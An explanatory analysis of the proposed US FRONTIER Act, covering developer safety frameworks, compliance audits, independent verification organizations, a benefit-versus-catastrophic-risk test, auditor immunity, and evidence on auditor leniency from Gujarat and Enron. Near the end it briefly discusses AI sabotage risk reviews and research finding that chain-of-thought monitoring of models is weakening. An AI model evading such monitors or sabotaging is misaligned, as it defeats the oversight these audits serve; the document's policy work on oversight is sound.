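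Section 4(e) bars a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement in a model report, or conveying a false impression, about anything the report must cover. A company that ran five tests for biological risk and reported only the four reassuring ones would probably violate this rule, as well as the duty to list every assessment. The bill exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, such as an honest estimate that later proved wrong.

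The ban does not cover the framework. If a framework falsely described the company's practices, the government would have to rely on the company's duty to follow it. That duty should be enough if the company failed to take a particular step it had promised, but it would be harder to use against a misleading account of how dangerous the company's models are.

### Redactions and confidential releases

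Developers may redact their frameworks and model reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms", or to comply with other laws. Protecting risk-prevention mechanisms is sensible, since a full description of a filter could help someone get around it. But a safety framework is largely an account of how a company prevents risks, so a developer could try to use this ground to redact the most important parts.

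The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction, so the public would know that something was missing. The Under Secretary could write standards for the justifications. The developer would also have to keep the redacted material for at least five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. The bill has a procedure for challenging excessive redactions in IVO reports, which developers may redact only as far as reasonably necessary, but it has none for frameworks or model reports.

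A developer may also postpone publishing a model report if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. This could cover a model supplied to an intelligence agency, or one that a few software companies use to fix flaws before a public launch. The developer must give the Under Secretary the report by the time the confidential deployment begins, and must publish it when it first deploys the model without those obligations. If that never happens, the report can remain unpublished.

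### Registration

A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This requirement would take effect one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first enters the large tier, whichever is later. The statement would give the company's names, its main address and US offices, its owners and three contacts. The company would have to renew it every year, and sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model is transferred.

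The ownership disclosure rules are much stricter for private companies. A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more.

The Under Secretary would publish the list of registered developers and everything in their statements except the contact details. The bill gives no grounds for rejecting a complete statement, so a company with a poor safety record could still register.

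## The two kinds of outside check

Under the FRONTIER Act, a compliance auditor would check whether a developer follows its safety framework, and an IVO would judge whether a very large developer's framework and practices are good enough. King compares the compliance audit to glancing at a student's essay to see that it is complete and on topic, and the IVO's assessment to judging the essay's arguments more slowly.

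Press accounts often treat the two jobs as one, partly because the June draft from the U.S. House gave both to the IVO. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that arrangement correctly. An article that says IVOs check compliance is usually about the draft.

The bill still requires a developer to file a summary after each assessment that includes the IVO's "determination regarding the developer's conformance with its frontier AI framework", but the IVO's own report no longer has to contain one. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill but wants the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary requirement would be a good one to start with.

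### The compliance audit

Section 4(c) of the U.S. House bill requires a large developer to retain an auditor within one year of enactment, or within 90 days of entering the tier if that is later, and every year after that.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing methods and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It does not need a license. An accounting firm that had worked with a few safety researchers could probably qualify.

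Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The developer also chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. It is unclear whether a consultant that helped write a framework could later audit it, because a finished consulting contract may not count as a financial interest.

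The auditor is entitled to access all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and make the auditor work on its premises. The bill requires similar restrictions on IVOs to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored", but it sets no such limit for compliance audits. An auditor that had to review thousands of test records without taking notes would struggle to support its conclusions.

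The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where possible. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The lead auditor signs the report, which also lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest and the methods used.

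An auditor cannot punish a company, but the audit report could lead to a fine. If Alder, the invented company in the middle tier, broke its promise about outside biologists, the auditor would have to describe the deviation. Alder would then have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, which would give the Attorney General much of the evidence for a case. A company could pass its audit and still have broken the law in some smaller way, because section 4(a) requires compliance but the auditor checks only for substantial compliance.

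The Attorney General, who would have to bring the case, might not see the whole report. Section 4(c) gives both the Attorney General and the Under Secretary a redacted copy. A separate rule requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they redact, but it does not mention the Attorney General.

The bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit. If the first frameworks came out in January 2028, an auditor that wanted to examine a full year of compliance might not report until early 2029.

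### Where the IVO comes from

The IVO is based on an academic proposal called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

In their design, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators. Each company hires one of them to work out the detailed methods and supervise it, while the government checks that the regulators are achieving those results. Regulators compete for customers, for example by finding cheaper or less disruptive methods, but they are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because the government sets that level for all of them.

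Hadfield later worked on the IVO model with colleagues at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an op-ed on the June draft, Hadfield argues that Congress should not simply pay a government office to test the models, because adequate tests do not exist yet. Much of the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers. Hadfield expects a market with guaranteed customers to attract money and talent to the problem.

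States took up the idea before Congress did. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia passed a law in 2026 to study IVOs, though earlier versions of the bill would have set up a licensing system. Illinois chose to require outside audits without licensing the auditors.

King thinks competition would reward good work, because developers would avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But they might also avoid one with a reputation for being strict. Bullock raises this objection to the Illinois law, arguing that auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. King replies that an IVO that did shoddy work would lose its license.

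That depends on whether the government can tell which IVOs do shoddy work. A regulator can measure car exhaust directly, but catastrophes are rare, so an IVO with poor methods could have as clean a record as a good one for years. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and preventing rare catastrophes is one of the harder cases.

The bill also gives IVOs less power than the original proposal did. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would directly regulate the companies that hired them. An IVO could only assess a developer, recommend changes and report to the government.

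### Getting and losing a license

Section 3(c) gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules for licensing IVOs. Applicants would have to disclose their funding and submit a plan that covers:

- the tests and other methods they would use to judge a developer's safety measures
- how they would recommend corrective action and check that the developer carried it out
- how they would keep their methods up to date
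- which subcontractors they would use, and the qualifications of everyone doing the assessments

Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, could advise on the decision.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if the plan turns out to be misleading, if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if the IVO loses its independence. An IVO also loses its license if new technology makes its methods obsolete or if it fails to meet its obligations under section 5.

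An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified did not achieve acceptable mitigation. The bill adds an exception that the June draft lacked. An IVO keeps its license if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out that remedy.

A very large developer would have one year to retain an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a customer. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the Under Secretary then issued the first license on 1 January 2028, Cedar, the invented company in the top tier, would have until 1 January 2029 to retain an IVO. The first report might not arrive until July 2029.

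The bill sets no deadline for issuing the first license, so the delay could be longer. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market to take years to set up, according to the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Section 7 would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

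### One assessment, day by day

An IVO must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks justify it. It has a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and a developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day. The IVO must describe in its report any serious limits on what it could see. It can hire specialists, such as a biology laboratory, for part of the work, but it remains responsible for the whole assessment.

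Suppose Cedar's IVO finds that skilled testers can often get past the filter meant to stop Cedar's model from helping with biological weapons. The IVO recommends that Cedar improve the filter and, until then, offer the model's advanced biology features only to approved laboratories. It finishes its report on 1 March.

| Date | Day | What must happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The IVO sends its report to Cedar and the Under Secretary at the same time |
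| 15 March | 14 | Cedar tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations |
| 22 March | 21 | The IVO gives Cedar a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 March | 30 | Cedar files a post-assessment report, including the IVO's opinion, with the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and redacted copy of the IVO's original report |

The Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as Cedar, so Cedar cannot ask for changes to the final version before the government sees it. On 15 March, Cedar replies that it will improve the filter by June but will keep the biology features open to everyone. The IVO answers that this is inadequate.

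The public might never learn about this disagreement. Cedar must publish the IVO's original report, including any recommendations it has no grounds to redact, but it does not have to publish its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. State attorneys general who sign up for IVO reports would not automatically receive either document. Publishing both, with the same redactions, would show whether Cedar had accepted the advice.

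If an IVO learns that an earlier finding is no longer valid, perhaps because Cedar's model turns out to have an ability that nobody had tested for, it has seven days to send a supplemental report to Cedar and the Under Secretary. Cedar then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has another seven to judge the response. Cedar must file both documents with the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. The bill does not require anyone to publish a supplemental report, so the public could go on relying on a favorable finding that the IVO had withdrawn.

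The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to confirm an IVO's findings, check whether a developer has carried out recommendations, or follow up on a safety incident.

### Acceptable mitigation

The IVO must judge whether a developer achieves acceptable mitigation, which the bill defines as enough risk reduction that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In economic terms, the expected benefits must exceed the expected harm that remains after safeguards. An IVO could estimate the expected harm from one kind of disaster by multiplying its probability by the damage it would do.

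Suppose the main danger from Cedar's model is that someone uses it to create a disease that kills a million people. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, a round figure close to what US agencies use, the disaster would cost $10 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of it would count as an expected harm of $10 billion.

The benefits depend on whom the IVO counts and what it compares the model with. Suppose the model will bring $50 billion in benefits worldwide, including $15 billion for Americans. Many users could do most of the same work with Cedar's previous model, so the new one adds only $5 billion worldwide. The table shows the verdict for each way of counting.

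| Chance of the disaster | Expected harm | All benefits ($50 billion) | Benefits to Americans ($15 billion) | Gain over the previous model ($5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 400 | $25 billion | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

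The bill does not specify which column to use. An IVO that counted only the gain over the previous model should also subtract any danger the previous model already posed, which could make the new one look safer again.

The probability of a catastrophe is at least as hard to settle. The Food and Drug Administration also weighs benefits against risks when it approves a drug, but it has clinical trials that measure both. Nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model leads to a catastrophe, and two competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. In the table, a difference that large often changes the verdict. Hadfield makes the related point in the op-ed that researchers still cannot say when they have tested a system enough to call it safe.

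The definition has some odd results even when everyone agrees on the numbers. On the most generous count, Cedar could release a model with a 1 in 400 chance of causing a million deaths. For a more useful model, with $500 billion in benefits, the test would allow any chance of that below 1 in 20. The people at risk might also receive few of the benefits. And while every kind of benefit seems to count, the test counts only catastrophic harms, so fraud or job losses would not affect the result.

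A fixed limit on risk, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, would be stricter in most of these cases and would avoid any argument about benefits. But an IVO would still need to estimate the probability. A fixed limit could also block a model with unusually large benefits, such as one that helped prevent a pandemic.

The bill only partly settles who would choose the numbers. Hadfield wrote that under the June draft the government would decide what risk was acceptable. Under the bill, each applicant proposes its own methods and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to fix the value of a life, specify whose benefits count and make IVOs show how the result changes with the probability. If the rules left these choices to the IVOs, Cedar could look for one whose assumptions suited it.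 Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard for companies and their verifiers, but the standard would vary in practice if each IVO calculated it differently.

Carson objects that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model. This is right about the release decision, since a developer can release a model without an IVO's approval. It is less fair to the top tier, where an IVO must make its own judgment and report it to the government. In the middle tier, nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its models' benefits outweighed their risks.

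### Whether a developer must fix what the IVO finds

The bill does not plainly require a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendations. Cedar rejected the most important one, but it replied on time, filed its report and published what it had to. Section 5's list of violations that can lead to a fine includes refusing access and failing to file a report, but not refusing to take corrective action.

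Bullock found that, under the June draft, a developer that hired an auditor and gave it access might not have had to do anything meaningful about the auditor's findings. Bullock added that Trahan's office seemed willing to fix the problem.

The bill only partly closes this gap. The draft called for developers to describe the actions they had taken, "if any", to carry out the changes they had promised. The bill omits "if any" and calls for a description of the actions a developer "has taken or intends to take" to implement the IVO's recommendations. The government could argue that a reply of "nothing" would violate this duty. But a developer only has to describe actions, and Cedar met that requirement by promising a better filter.

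The new exception for IVOs protects an IVO's license when a model is unsafe because of the developer's "failure to implement such corrective actions". This shows that the drafters expected some developers to refuse to make the corrections, but they did not add a penalty for developers who refuse.

The Under Secretary might be able to create a duty for developers to take corrective action by regulation. Section 3(c)(4) calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", and section 5(b) refers to "corrective action obligations under this section". Together, these phrases suggest that Congress expected developers to have such obligations. But section 3(c) is about licensing and overseeing IVOs, and only an IVO can lose a license, so a court might decide that the IVO is also the one that must take corrective action. The June draft contained the same wording on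 corrective action and loss of license, and Bullock warned against relying on the agency's rulemaking power because courts have become skeptical of reading such powers broadly. Even if a court upheld the rule, the list of violations in section 5 would not clearly allow a fine for breaking it.

The Under Secretary could also make it a minimum requirement that every very large developer promise in its safety framework to carry out its IVO's recommendations. If a developer made that promise, section 4(a) would require it to comply, with fines of up to $1 million a day. But the bill does not clearly make the minimum requirements binding, so a developer might leave the promise out.

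Developers would still have reasons to listen to their IVOs. The public could read at least part of the criticism, and after a disaster, victims suing the developer could cite a written warning it had ignored. These pressures would be weakest when a developer was in a close race with competitors and believed a disaster was unlikely.

Hadfield was more optimistic about the June draft, writing that an attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. But the draft allowed court orders only to enforce its own provisions, and none clearly required a developer to achieve acceptable mitigation. Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC* that the draft gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release. The bill's emergency powers partly provide one, but they would not help with a serious weakness that was not yet an imminent danger.

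Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it still had some flaws. The statement that Trahan's office circulated does not identify them.

Congress could require a developer to carry out each recommendation by a set date unless the Under Secretary approved an alternative, and add refusal to the list of violations. Giving the Under Secretary the final decision would be fairer to developers, because an IVO can be wrong. It would also make the requirement more likely to survive a legal challenge, because courts have been wary of laws that let a private organization regulate other companies without government control.

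### Immunity from lawsuits

With one narrow exception, Section 5(q) would bar lawsuits against an IVO for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed while licensed. This immunity would not cover the developer or the auditors who carry out compliance audits.

The exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and ignored an obvious risk so great that harm was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Even serious carelessness would not be enough.

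If an IVO forgot to run a planned test, and the missed weakness led to an attack that killed 200 people, the victims' families could not sue the IVO. If its lead assessor had instead seen the test fail and signed a favorable report to keep the customer, the families might have a case. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They would also have to survive an early motion to dismiss before they could demand documents from the IVO, and those documents might be the only proof of what the assessor knew.

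An IVO that followed the bill and all the Under Secretary's rules and guidance could not be guilty of willful misconduct. The exception covers only death and physical injury, so if an attack destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the IVO even if it had lied.

The June draft had nearly the same immunity. It also required families to set out detailed facts about each part of their claim at the start. The bill drops that requirement. Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentioned the immunity in its summary of the draft but not in its summary of the bill.

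The best argument for immunity is that IVOs might not exist without it. A single catastrophe could lead to claims for many billions of dollars, far more than a small testing organization could pay or insure against. Even a careful IVO would sometimes miss a danger, and a jury that knew about the disaster might find the mistake hard to forgive. It would also be harsh to make an IVO pay for a weakness it had reported but had no power to make the developer fix.

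The argument against immunity is that a developer chooses and pays its IVO, which gives the IVO a reason to be lenient. The threat of a lawsuit would give it a reason to be strict. Without that threat, the main penalty for careless work would be the loss of a license, and the carelessness might be discovered only after a disaster. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. Immunity would also leave victims with nobody to sue but the developer, which might be unable to pay for the damage from a large catastrophe.

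Some protection seems necessary, but the bill goes further than this argument requires. Congress could cap an IVO's liability and require it to carry insurance up to that cap. Congress could also let victims sue for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, and for property losses caused by deliberate lies. An honest IVO would then know its maximum loss, and insurers would have a reason to examine its methods before it assessed anyone.

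The sponsors should also clarify whether the immunity covers subcontractors. The bill puts a subcontractor "in the place of" the IVO and gives it the same obligations, but grants immunity only to a licensed IVO. A biology laboratory that tested part of Cedar's model might therefore face lawsuits even though the IVO that hired it was immune from them. Specialist laboratories could refuse the work for that reason, and IVOs would need their help most with tests related to biological and chemical weapons.

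## Whether paid outside auditors can do this work

The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors that developers choose and pay. These auditors would have to report honestly on a customer that could replace them, and they would need the skill to judge risks that are hard to measure. Evidence from other industries gives good reason to worry about their honesty. As for skill, a few organizations already do similar work for AI developers, but usually with much less access than an IVO would have.

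### The incentive to be lenient

As Bullock warned about the Illinois law, auditors that depend on the companies they audit may compete to be lenient. A lenient auditor can also charge less, because it needs little evidence for a conclusion settled in advance. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes these incentives and cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so an auditor could be lenient without meaning to be.

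Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Still, some auditors do good work for the companies that pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products. Manufacturers pay for its certification because shoppers may avoid products without it, and shoppers would stop trusting the label if the tests became lax. This pressure would be weaker for catastrophic risk, because most victims of an AI disaster would probably not be the developer's customers. Pollution is a closer comparison, since people downstream of a factory may never buy anything from it.

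### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to both the factory and the state regulator. The written rules included several safeguards that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit no more than 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

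Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old arrangements. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

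- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

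In the old system, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the legal limits, but back-checks of the factories found about 56%. The gap was clearest for airborne particles. Auditors reported 73% of factories just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range. Back-checks found only 19% there, and 59% of the back-check readings were over the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the factories that the researchers had assigned to them. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than the honesty of particular firms. The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones improved most.

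The factories had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the trial. A developer that ignored an IVO's advice would face no such clear penalty.

The researchers made the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another, because back-checks would do little if a factory could keep rehiring a lenient auditor, and random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

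Gujarat's regulator gave most audit reports only a cursory review, whereas journalists, researchers and competitors would read the published parts of an IVO's report. Crude fabrication would therefore be riskier for an IVO than it was for Gujarat's auditors. But an IVO that wanted to please Cedar, the hypothetical company in the top tier, could do so without fabricating anything. It could estimate the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and nobody could easily prove it wrong.

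### Enron and its auditor

Large and respected auditors face the same temptation. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for non-audit work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. The next month, Enron complained about an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of its methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

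Brundage and colleagues use Enron to illustrate what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Enron was a very important client for Andersen's Houston office, but it provided less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. An IVO would depend far more on each customer. The top tier probably has only about five companies, so an IVO might have two customers and lose half its income if one left.

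Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act created an oversight board that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and Brundage and colleagues find that conflicts of interest remain a problem. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

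### How the bill compares

The table compares the Gujarat trial with the two checks in the U.S. House of Representatives text.

| | Gujarat trial | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, but the fee cannot depend on the results | The developer, with any limits left to regulations |
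| Independent back-checks | A random 20% of readings, unannounced | None | Only if the Under Secretary orders one |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | No | No |
| Main penalty for a false report | Decertification | None in the bill | Loss of license |

The bill bans financial ties between a developer and its compliance auditor but leaves the equivalent rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary. Those rules could ban fees that depend on an assessment's results, or make staff wait before moving between an IVO and a developer it assessed. Brundage and colleagues recommend such waiting periods, along with standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology calls auditor rotation and independent selection "standard fixes" for the problem.

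Rotation alone might not achieve much, because Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its audits were failing. Independent selection is more promising, but the Under Secretary may not have the power to impose it. The bill requires each very large developer to "retain" an IVO, and a court could easily take that to mean the developer chooses. For compliance audits, the Under Secretary can set report formats and procedures but has no clear power to add rules on who chooses the auditor. Congress would need to write independent selection into the bill.

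Back-checks of IVOs would be much easier to introduce. The Under Secretary can already order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the bill doesn't require these checks to be random or regular, or require a different IVO to do them. If Cedar's IVO repeated its own work, it would probably repeat its mistakes. The Under Secretary could instead announce that another IVO would recheck a random fifth of all findings.

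A central fund would also be simple to run with five companies paying into it. Congress could add a charge for audits to the bill's registration fee and have the government pay the auditors.

The best objection to assigning auditors is that it would remove the competition for customers that regulatory markets depend on. A slow or careless IVO would keep getting work, and a developer might have to share its secrets with an organization it had good reason to distrust. The government could manage both problems by assigning more work to IVOs whose findings held up under back-checks, so that they competed on accuracy, and by letting a developer reject an IVO for a specific reason, such as a past security breach.

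### Whether the threat of losing a license is enough

King relies on the threat of losing a license to deter IVOs from doing bad work. Auditors in Gujarat could also lose their certification, but their work got little oversight and many still reported false readings.

Taking away an IVO's license may also be too severe a penalty to use often. The bill does not provide for fines against IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have few options between ordering corrections and taking away the license. If there were only two or three IVOs, closing one could leave several developers without an assessor. Accounting had this problem after Enron, when Andersen's collapse reduced the number of very large firms from five to four. The Under Secretary would find it easier to punish a moderately careless IVO with a fine or a temporary ban on new customers.

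Compliance auditors would not even face this threat, because they do not need a license.

### What auditors have been allowed to see

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of frontier developers as of December 2025. Many of the paper's authors have an interest in such audits because they work at organizations that would carry them out or promote them, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom. They nevertheless reported that nobody was yet conducting frontier AI audits as a regular practice, under a definition that requires deep and secure access to non-public information.

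Most evaluators could only send a model questions and study its answers, as any customer can. A few got early access. Government institutes sometimes saw more, such as internal documents and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem). Evaluators rarely got access to a model's internal workings. Companies usually set the terms in confidential contracts, and evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill and sometimes their money. Most assessments happened only once and focused on the model, with little attention to how the company made decisions.

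The FRONTIER Act would improve this immediately, because IVOs would have a legal right of access and would not have to bargain for it.

Access alone does not make an audit reliable. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which is how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions.

| Level | Time needed | What the auditor examines | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
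| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some internal information about it | Possible, with early pilots completed |
| 2: Moderate | Months, at least | Parts of the model's internal workings, company documents and decisions, and staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026, given enough investment |
| 3: High | Several years | All models in full, and anything else that causes concern | Not yet feasible |
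| 4: Very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance, closely enough to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first audits at level 1. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The bill does not specify a level. An IVO would have to examine a company's framework, governance and internal use of its models, which probably requires at least level 2. The IVO's continuing role and broad right of access are closer to level 3. The first IVOs might therefore be legally allowed to look almost anywhere but lack the methods to use all that access well.

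This would matter most if a developer were dishonest. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the two lower levels to catch some honest mistakes but be less likely to catch deliberate deception. If Cedar hid a dangerous test result, its IVO might well miss it, and readers of a favorable report could wrongly assume the IVO had ruled out deception. The Under Secretary could reduce the confusion by requiring every IVO to state its level of assurance.

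An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. Cedar's public model might have excellent safeguards while its engineers use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. Cedar might also loosen a filter the week after the IVO tested it. The bill partly addresses this by covering internal use and requiring a new report when an IVO learns that an old finding no longer holds. But the IVO would first have to notice the change, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring.

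### Missing methods

The lack of test methods, which the Institute for Security and Technology noted in OpenAI's proposal, would also be a problem for IVOs. In June 2026, there was no agreed way to test whether people could lose control of a model, or even whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

Letting each IVO propose its own methods is sensible while the science is young, but it would make their verdicts hard to compare.

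It would also make back-checks harder to interpret. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, with the same technology, so a large and repeated difference was good evidence of false reporting. But two honest IVOs could use different tests and disagree about whether Cedar's model was safe. The government would learn much more from back-checks of narrow factual findings, such as how often skilled testers got past the model's biology filter, than from back-checks of the IVO's overall judgment that the model's benefits outweighed its risks.

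Some of the evidence that auditors need is also becoming less reliable. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models before release, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and chain of thought. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), UK AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

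An IVO that reads a model's chain of thought may therefore learn less about why the model acted as it did, so finding nothing suspicious would be weaker evidence of safety. If a developer relies on monitoring as a safeguard, the IVO's approval of that safeguard for one model may also not hold for the next.

An IVO would have to describe such limits in its report, but the bill does not specify what happens if those limits prevent the IVO from reaching a conclusion. The Under Secretary should require IVOs to state plainly when the evidence is insufficient, and should decide whether a developer must then restrict the model until better evidence is available. Otherwise, IVOs would be under pressure to give firm verdicts that their tests could not support.

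### How many organizations could do the work

The pool of qualified auditors is very small. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that it "does not meaningfully exist today". Brundage and colleagues describe a growing field of evaluators, but these evaluators work with only a few developers and rarely examine a whole company.

The bill would need only a small auditing industry. Five very large developers would need at least ten IVO reports a year, as well as five compliance audits. If an IVO could serve two developers at once, three IVOs would be enough. But each would need experts in biology, cybersecurity, machine learning and corporate governance, or subcontractors who could supply them. Many people with the right experience have worked for the companies they would assess, and some existing evaluators have received money from those companies, so strict independence rules would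 further reduce the already small pool of qualified auditors.

The bill's timetable could make the shortage worse. The first license would start the one-year deadline for all existing very large developers, even if that IVO had room for only one of them. Unless the Under Secretary licensed others in time, the remaining developers could face fines for failing to hire an IVO when none was available, and the Under Secretary would be under pressure to license weak applicants. A better rule would start each developer's deadline only when an IVO could take it on.

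The Government Accountability Office's yearly report under section 7 would give Congress some warning of these problems. It would have to cover anything that makes it hard for new IVOs to enter the market and recommend ways to protect IVOs' independence. It could show, for instance, that one developer provided most of an IVO's income.

The first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might be no licensed IVOs to study. Later reports would be more useful, but the bill does not require the Office to check whether IVOs' findings are correct or to study compliance auditors. The Office could recommend a change such as random assignment, but Congress would have to pass it.

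Hadfield expects guaranteed customers to ease the shortage by attracting money and talent. The outside audits that leading developers have promised under a White House accord may create some demand sooner. The bill's slow start would also help, since the first IVO reports might not arrive until 2029.

Evidence from Gujarat partly supports this prediction. The state's audit requirement created a market, with 42 firms auditing factories in the trial's first year, but many of them sold false readings. A legal requirement can attract auditors, but how they work also depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their results.

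Congress could avoid relying on a new profession by having the government assess developers itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that governments usually use private assessors when officials have too much work, which is unlikely with about five developers. Government assessors could be quicker to organize, would not depend on developers for fees, and could work more easily with classified information about weapons.

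Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough technical experts and to keep up with the industry, and that no single institution should hold too much power over AI. Hiring would be especially hard for the Under Secretary, whose office would have no special power to pay higher salaries.

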